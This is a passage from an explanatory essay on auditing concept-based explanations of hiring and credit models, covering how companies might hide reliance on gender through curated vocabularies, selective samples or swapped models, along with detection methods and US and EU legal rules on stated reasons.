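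Del Giudice and Gangestad warn that a few poorly justified options can make most of the combinations in this kind of analysis unsound. If a study involves five decisions with two options each, and only one option in each pair is well justified, only 1 of the 32 combinations is sound. A company could exploit this by demanding that the auditor include many generators that rarely mention gender.

The analogy with statistics also has a limit. Simonsohn and colleagues want to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, and they point out that adding or dropping a control variable often changes what an estimate means. Leaving gender out of a vocabulary likewise changes what the weight on every proxy means, so averaging the weight on "team sport" over all 200 lists would make little sense. The comparison can show how common the omission is, but not how much the model relies on gender.

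Their significance test is also hard to apply to résumés. They shuffled the names among the hurricanes, reran all 1,728 analyses and repeated this many times to see what results to expect if names had no effect. Shuffling gender among real résumés would also break gender's links with career gaps and team sports, so a significant result could reflect only those links. The test would work if someone assigned gendered names to the résumés at random, but the auditor would have to run the model again.

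### Can a test find the missing concept by itself?

All these tests require the auditor to suspect gender in advance. An auditor with access to the model's internal activations could instead look for signs that some concept is missing from the vocabulary. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) offers such a test.

Parisini and colleagues call a hidden concept "frustrating" if it contradicts the relationship between known concepts. Their example is a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and knows only two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. When the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

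To look for one, they train a concept bottleneck on the known concepts and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features without using labels. A small third network, trained on the same task, shows which directions in the activations matter for the prediction. Two known concepts $r$ and $l$ and an unlabelled feature $j$ are frustrated if

$$\text{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

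where $Z_{rl}$ measures how far the two known concepts point in the same direction, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ measure how far each of them aligns with the feature. All three measures give more weight to directions that matter for the prediction.

In one test, the task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, and the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment. Frustration between them was higher when the bottleneck lacked a third concept, sentiment intensity, than when that concept was included. The difference was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.0488$), and a test on pictures of gulls and terns gave the same $p$-value. Parisini and colleagues compared vocabularies with and without a concept they had chosen to withhold. They don't provide a threshold that an auditor could use to identify a single vocabulary as incomplete.

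The test would probably miss gender in the constructed example. All twenty proxies are more common among men and correlate positively with one another, so the signs agree. They would still agree if the vocabulary included a concept more common among women, such as membership of a women's organisation, because it would correlate negatively with the others, as gender predicts. The signs agree whenever gender is the only reason the proxies correlate. The test could detect gender only if something else reversed the correlation between two proxies, for example if people who play team sports tended to write less assertively even though team sports and assertive writing are both more common among men.

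### When nobody recorded gender

The error, grouping and refitting tests all require each applicant's gender, which many companies don't record. The auditor can ask applicants, but some will decline, and those who answer may differ from the rest.

The auditor could also guess gender from first names, but mistakes affect some tests more than others. If the auditor misreads the gender of one applicant in ten at random, the error correlation with twenty proxies falls only from 0.29 to 0.23, while the refitted weight on gender, as shown earlier, falls from 1 to 0.16. An auditor with unreliable labels therefore has more reason to trust the error test than the refit. Mistakes that aren't random could be worse. For instance, names from some countries are harder to classify, so the test might work poorly for those applicants.

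Tan and colleagues have a test for missing features that needs no gender labels. It compares the errors of a model fitted to the black box's scores with those of a model fitted to actual outcomes. If the black box used a feature that predicts the outcome but isn't in the auditor's data, both fitted models should be wrong about the same people, so the sizes of their errors should correlate.

The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, which suggests that the ProPublica data lacked something COMPAS used. It was close to zero for the other three scores tested. Adding more people to the data didn't seem to solve the problem. Even flexible models missed COMPAS scores by about 2 points on a 10-point scale, and adding 3,000 people reduced the typical error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

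This test detects a missing feature only if that feature also predicts the outcome. It can therefore detect a hidden bonus for men that tracks real performance, but not one that is purely discriminatory, which is the worst kind of reliance on gender. If men and women with the same experience perform equally well, gender doesn't help predict performance once experience is known, so a model's bonus for men won't show up in the outcome model's errors. The test also can't identify the missing feature.

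### What the formal results cover

In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate. The result concerns demographic parity, and it is less bleak than it sounds. Suppose a surrogate makes the same kinds of mistake equally often for men and women. If $\Delta_B$ is the model's gap in invitation rates, the surrogate's gap is

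$$\Delta_I = \Delta_B\,(T - F)$$

where $T$ is the share of the model's invitations that the surrogate reproduces, and $F$ is the share of its rejections that the surrogate turns into invitations. With $T = 0.95$ and $F = 0.05$, a gap of 20 percentage points appears as 18. Even an honest surrogate therefore tends to make an unfair model look slightly fairer.

The second half of their result is more useful to auditors. Comparing $T$ and $F$ between groups is enough to detect any further understatement. Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' patterns of errors and raises an alarm if it exceeds a set threshold. On the COMPAS data, for one combination of model and surrogate, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence.

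A company that knows about the detector can try to stay below its threshold. In a test on one COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, such a company could still produce an accurate surrogate with no gap when the threshold was 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could achieve was 10.7 points. A strict threshold therefore helps a lot, but it must still be high enough to allow for the understatement that honest surrogates produce.

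FRAUD-Detect assumes yes-or-no decisions, two known groups and a single surrogate for the whole model. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested it only on tabular data. Because it uses only the outputs, it would also run on a concept surrogate. But it tests for a hidden gap, while a curated vocabulary mainly hides the reason for the gap. In the constructed example with twenty proxies, where everyone above 0 is invited, $T$ is about 95% for men and 91% for women, and $F$ is about 9% for men and 5% for women. The divergence is at most about 0.03, which would pass most of the thresholds Shamsabadi and colleagues tried. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would pass every threshold, even if it attributed the whole gap to the wrong concepts.

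The company may also control which records the auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies the case of a company that picks a sample that looks fair but still resembles its full data. The paper judges fairness by a common American benchmark, under which the group with the lower selection rate should be selected at least 80% as often as the other.

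Suppose a company invites 28% of women and 40% of men from a very large pool, a ratio of 0.70. It gives an auditor the records of 500 women and 500 men. A random sample would contain about 140 invited women and 200 invited men, give or take about 10 of each. If the company instead chooses a sample with 155 and 190, the ratio rises to 0.82, and the numbers are still within ordinary chance variation. With 5,000 of each, the same proportional shift would be obvious.

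Lafargue and colleagues' defence relies on a supervisory authority that has the full dataset and tests statistically whether the sample is representative. Without one, the auditor can only trust the company's claim that it is. They work mainly with tables and don't study explanations. They say their tests could run on text turned into numbers, though ordinary distances between those numbers may not reflect differences in meaning. A company that picks the sample can also influence a surrogate, for instance by choosing résumés in which the proxies fit the model's scores unusually well, so an auditor should draw the sample from the full records whenever possible.

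### Companies that treat auditors differently

A company could also show the auditor one model and use another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this can do. In their setting, the auditor checks the model's decisions on at most $B$ people. The company must keep those decisions but can change all the others. The gap between the groups can then grow by at least

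$$\max\left\{\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right\}$$

where $N$ is the number of people whose decisions the company would want to change, and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the audited model invites 400 of the men and 300 of the women. To widen the gap in invitation rates, the company would invite the 600 rejected men and reject the 300 invited women, so $N$ is 900. An auditor who checks 500 people leaves at least 400 of these decisions open to change, even if all 500 are people whose decisions the company wanted to change. The gap can therefore grow from 10 percentage points to 50.

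This is a worst case, because Verma and colleagues assume that the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions. When they limited the company to ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks, it did less damage than the formula allows. They consider yes-or-no decisions and demographic parity but don't cover explanations, for which the implication is, if anything, worse. A surrogate fitted to the audited résumés describes the model that the company showed the auditor, and the surrogate's weights may be unrelated to the model in use.

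The natural response is to audit decisions that the company has already made about real applicants, without announcing in advance which ones. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that a language model provider answers audit queries like any others, because the queries come from the auditors' own data and look like ordinary traffic. This assumption may fail for edited résumés. If two versions of a résumé arrive within a minute, differing only in the name and pronouns, a company could recognise the test and return the same score for both. An auditor can make the test harder to recognise by sending the versions days apart and from different accounts, mixed with other applications.

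A single auditor rarely has enough realistic data, so Biswas and colleagues let several auditors pool their counts without sharing the underlying texts. This gives the provider another way to hide unfairness, because some auditors may secretly work for it. In one simulated audit with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make an unfair model look fair. Biswas and colleagues counter this by having auditors report in rounds and giving less weight to any whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. In their experiments, clearly unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. However, the researchers assumed that the dishonest auditors didn't coordinate with one another.

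Biswas and colleagues also treat everything the provider reports about its own system as unverifiable, and trust only the answers to the auditors' queries. Under that rule, auditors could not use the provider's concept scores, which would rule out the simplest forms of the grouping and refitting tests. An auditor who has the texts can instead score the concepts independently, using the provider's definitions. If these scores reproduce the model's outputs much less well than the provider's scores do, that may be a sign of leakage.

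## How can bad faith be told from a poor choice?

Suppose an auditor swaps the names and pronouns on the résumé company's applications, and the model's scores move by 2 points where the five-row table predicts no change. The auditor may then want to know whether someone at the company intended this. There are three separate findings to make:

1. The explanation is misleading about gender.
2. The company could have known that.
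3. The company chose the vocabulary for that reason.

The edited résumés establish only the first finding, because the model would respond in the same way whoever wrote the list and whatever their motives. The second depends on what information the company had or could easily have obtained. If its pipeline proposed the concept "mentions a women's organisation" and someone deleted it, or if the company could easily have run the same name swap itself, it could have known. The third depends on people's reasons, so the auditor needs evidence about how they made the list.

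For someone who relies on the table, the first finding is enough. Arcuschin and colleagues say the same about language models' written reasoning, where a missing factor undermines oversight whether or not anyone concealed it deliberately. Intent matters for what happens next. A company that made a poor choice needs a better pipeline, but deliberate concealment gives the auditor a reason to distrust the company's other documents, and perhaps grounds for a penalty.

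### Honest ways to lose the gender row

A vocabulary can lose gender at several points without anyone wanting to hide it:

- The language model that writes the candidate list may avoid sensitive terms.
- A reviewer may delete every concept that isn't relevant to the job, including gender.
- A lawyer may advise against printing "gender" next to a hiring score, for fear that readers will take the row as an admission.
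- The display may have room for five concepts when gender ranks sixth.
- A quality check may drop a concept that nobody could measure cleanly.

The last of these happened to age in Arcuschin and colleagues' search for hidden biases. The language model that ran the check was fallible. It came within one rating point of human annotators 80% of the time, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that it may have rejected some clean edits.

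The pipeline's rule about mentions could also remove a concept by mistake, particularly ethnicity or religion. In the test with known answers, all six of the secret biases that the pipeline missed were lost this way, because the detector reacted to related terms in ordinary financial reasoning. Someone who saw only a final list without ethnicity could not tell this kind of error from a deliberate deletion.

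There is only indirect evidence on whether language models leave protected attributes out of the lists they write. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments, the generator proposed gender, race, ethnicity and religion. The researchers repeated the loan task five times for one model with different random seeds, and found a gender effect every time and an effect of good English in four runs. So language models can name protected attributes, and do so fairly consistently when the prompt draws attention to them, as this one did. A neutral prompt might give different results.

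An auditor can test a company's claim that the generator left out a gendered concept by running the documented prompt again, perhaps 50 times. The claim is a poor excuse if 48 of the 50 candidate lists contain such a concept, but a good one if only 5 do, at least for the missing concept. The company also chose the prompt, and the language model may have changed since, so the auditor should ask for the original output as well.

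### How much a flattering list proves

Comparing a company's list with many other vocabularies, as described in the previous section, can show that the list is unusually flattering. The hypothetical example below shows what that implies about intent.

Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 companies whose models rely on gender, and 100 of them chose their vocabularies in bad faith. The regulator flags a company if its vocabulary is among the 1% of comparable vocabularies that make its model look best. Suppose this catches half the bad-faith companies, which is plausible because a company that keeps rerunning a pipeline has an even chance of getting such a vocabulary within 69 runs.

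If 1% of honest companies land there, the regulator flags 50 bad-faith companies and 9 honest ones. The probability that a flagged company acted in bad faith is 50 out of 59, or about 85%.

Now suppose that 30% of the honest companies routinely strip demographic terms from every explanation, and this always puts their lists in the top 1%. The regulator flags those 270 companies, about 6 of the other 630 honest ones, and the same 50 as before. The probability falls to 50 out of 326, or about 15%.

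In symbols, with $B$ for bad faith, $H$ for honesty and $F$ for a flattering list,

$$P(B \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(F \mid B)\,P(B) + P(F \mid H)\,P(H)}$$

Only $P(F \mid H)$ changed between the two cases, from 0.01 to $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.307$. "The most flattering 1%" refers to the regulator's own pool of lists. That figure equals the chance that an honest company would disclose such a list only if honest companies produce their lists the way the regulator produced the pool.

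The result also depends on how common bad faith is to begin with:

| Honest companies that strip demographic terms | 2% act in bad faith | 10% act in bad faith | 30% act in bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 85% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 48% | 78% |
| 30% | 3% | 15% | 41% |

With the original 10%, the probability falls below half if just one honest company in twenty has a stripping policy. Before it could infer much from a flattering list, a regulator would have to estimate that share, for instance by asking many companies how they prepare explanations.

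### Which records can tell the two apart

A record helps to the extent that honest and bad-faith companies would leave different ones.

| Record | Fits a poor choice | Fits bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate lists, with versions and dates | The generator never proposed a gendered concept | The generator proposed several, and someone removed them by hand |
| Reasons for deletions | One written rule, applied to every concept | Reasons that fit only the gendered concepts, or no reasons |
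| Order of events | Someone deleted the concepts before anyone fitted the surrogate | Someone deleted them after seeing a weight on gender |
| Internal bias tests | A sound test found no effect | A test found an effect before the list was final |

Auditors can check whether a company's stated reason for deleting a concept fits the rest of its list. A company that says it kept only job-relevant concepts, but deleted "mentions a women's organisation" and kept "team sport", wasn't following its own rule. Auditors can also check whether the company treats its other models the same way. If it strips demographic terms from all its explanations, including those for models that ignore gender, the policy is probably routine. If it strips them for only one model, and that model is biased, a routine policy is a much less likely explanation.

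The order of events may be the most informative evidence. In the earlier example, a company with a flattering list had a 15% probability of bad faith. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of bad-faith companies deleted gendered concepts after seeing that the model gave them weight, but only 5% of honest ones did. A late deletion then raises the probability to 68%. Suppose instead that the records contain a company-wide policy dated before anyone built the model, and that 60% of honest companies and 5% of bad-faith ones have such a policy. The probability then falls from 15% to about 1.5%.

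Even a late deletion can be honest. The analyst may have suspected that the weight on gender was spurious, as it can be when a surrogate scores another concept badly. An analyst with that suspicion would have reason to test the model with edited résumés, or at least to write the suspicion down. It's hard to think of an innocent explanation if the analyst ran that test, found that the model responded to gender, and deleted the row anyway.

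If auditors treat a bad test result as guilt and a missing test as innocence, they reward companies for not testing their models. This is a good reason to keep the second finding separate. A company that didn't run an easy test may not have acted in bad faith, but it could have known about the reliance, and a regulator can hold it responsible for that. Refusing to test can also be evidence of bad faith, which includes hiding reliance that a provider only suspects. An email in which an employee wrote "let's not run that, we won't like the answer" would be sufficient evidence.

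Missing records prove little unless the company had a duty to keep them. People lose files, and lawyers' advice is often confidential. A company can also write its reasons after the fact, so dated versions held by an outside party are better evidence than a memo produced for the audit.

### Rules that leave less to infer

Regulators could avoid much of this detective work by taking away some of the provider's choices.

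A company could register its vocabulary before fitting any explanation, so that it can't choose a list for the result it gives. If 1% of lists are highly flattering, a company that makes one list has a 1% chance of getting one, while a company that privately makes 100 has a 63% chance. The registration therefore has to cover the generator, the prompt and the number of runs, or the company can generate many lists and register the most flattering one. It also has to include some compulsory entries, because a company that already knows about its model's bias can register a list without gender. The main drawback is that nobody can register a concept they haven't thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues found an effect of Spanish in a hiring task whose job description mentioned no language preference, and a list fixed in advance would probably have missed it. Allowing later additions but no deletions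 would solve most of this problem.

Letting the auditor choose the vocabulary removes the company's discretion. But an auditor who knows little about the job may leave out a relevant concept, such as programming experience, and make a model appear to rely on gender when it doesn't. The auditor also needs the full texts to score new concepts, which raises privacy problems. And if the auditor uses the same list every year, companies can adjust their models to look good on it.

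The simplest remedy is to publish the rejected concepts with the reason for each rejection. Auditors would know what to test first, and deleting a concept would no longer be enough to hide it. Companies might respond by telling the generator not to propose demographic terms, which would leave none to reject, so they would have to publish the prompt too. They may also object that their lists are trade secrets, and few readers would go through hundreds of rejected concepts. Arcuschin and colleagues released their code and raw results, but researchers looking for bias have less to lose by publishing than a company defending its model.

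Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that anyone who deploys a black-box model has considerable discretion, which neither explanation methods nor regulation can completely remove. They conclude that a society that won't accept any discretion has to forbid such models and require ones that are interpretable by design. This would only partly help with concept vocabularies. A concept bottleneck bases the decision on the listed concepts, but someone still chooses the list, and the concept scores can still leak other information. Registration and published rejections would therefore be useful for bottlenecks too.

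### Credit refusals: a vocabulary set by regulation

American lenders already work with something close to a fixed vocabulary. When a lender refuses credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the applicant to specific reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the decision came from a scoring system, the lender can cite only factors that the system scored. The lender also can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant might not see, such as the age of a car.

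Other parts of the commentary are more permissive. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. Lenders don't have to give a set number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

This limit leaves room for choice, because the commentary accepts more than one way of picking the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It then cites the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here is a constructed case:

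| Factor | Points below those who just passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 13 | 12 |
| Payment history | 10 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 9 | 11 |
| Length of residence | 6 | 4 |
| Age of car | 5 | 7 |

When limited to four reasons, the first method includes length of residence but not the age of the car, while the second includes the age of the car but not length of residence. Length of residence could be a proxy for national origin, since recent immigrants have had less time to build it up. A lender that wanted to hide this factor could choose the second method, and its motive would be hard to prove. Fixing the method in advance would remove that option.

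The regulation also comes with sample forms that contain a checklist of reasons. According to the appendix reproduced on CustomsMobile, a lender can satisfy the requirement through "proper use" of these forms or design its own. A standard checklist has the advantage that no lender can tailor it to make a particular model look good, but it may omit the true reason. For example, two of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and a checklist designed for ordinary credit files is unlikely to include tone as a reason.

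The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders using artificial intelligence or complex credit models cannot rely on the checklist when its reasons don't accurately or specifically identify the real ones. The agency withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, along with a 2022 circular about refusals based on complex algorithms. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final". NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

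The withdrawn circular only interpreted a duty that the regulation already contained. The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B covered other subjects, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons. So a lender that ticks a convenient but false box still appears to break the rule, although it may be less likely to face enforcement.

Under this rule, a regulator can act on the first finding alone, because the stated reasons must be accurate regardless of why the lender chose them. The rule is hard to apply to text models because the commentary assumes a scoring system with separate factors. The concepts in a bottleneck fit that description well, provided their scores don't leak, but a surrogate's concepts don't, because the model never scored them. On a natural reading, explaining a refusal with a surrogate's innocuous proxies would break the rule even if the surrogate's fidelity were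 high, but a court might not agree.

### What European law requires of a reason

European law similarly emphasizes what the system actually did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

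The Court held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The résumé company's table is concise and intelligible, but if it attributes the effect of gender to team sports, it doesn't describe the principles the company's model applied.

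The Austrian court that referred the case worried that a company could supply false information if nobody could check it. Its expert had proposed that the agency disclose at least the personal data used (such as date of birth and sex), the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To allow checking, the agency would also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after. The ranges would reveal the sort of age brackets that can make age look unimportant. Most applicants couldn't do much with this information, but it's close to what an auditor would want.

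For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*) adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This seems to leave more room to choose what to disclose than the American rule against omitting a principal reason. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, asks that explanations include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome, in enough detail for people to recognise a violation of their rights. By that standard, an explanation couldn't leave out gender if the model had used it.

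It's uncertain when people will be able to use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law came into force that postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this postponement the law's most consequential change. Article 86 is a separate provision, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so the delay may affect it in practice.

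### When the law does ask about intent

Rules about stated reasons can avoid the question of intent, but intent has recently become more important elsewhere in American lending law. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which removed liability for disparate impact from the regulation, effective in July. Under the new commentary, quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a neutral-looking criterion now counts as discrimination only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics.

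The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If they win, applicants could again challenge a criterion for its effects, provided the criterion has no legitimate business justification.

Until then, someone who uses the regulation to challenge "length of residence" needs evidence of the lender's purpose in adopting it, which is separate from the purpose behind an explanation. A lender could adopt a proxy to exclude immigrants and describe it accurately, or could hide a bias that nobody intended to create. But much of the evidence of both purposes would come from the same files. If an internal test showed that length of residence barely improved predictions and mostly screened out immigrants, and the lender kept it anyway, that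 would help prove intent even if the factor appeared on every refusal letter.
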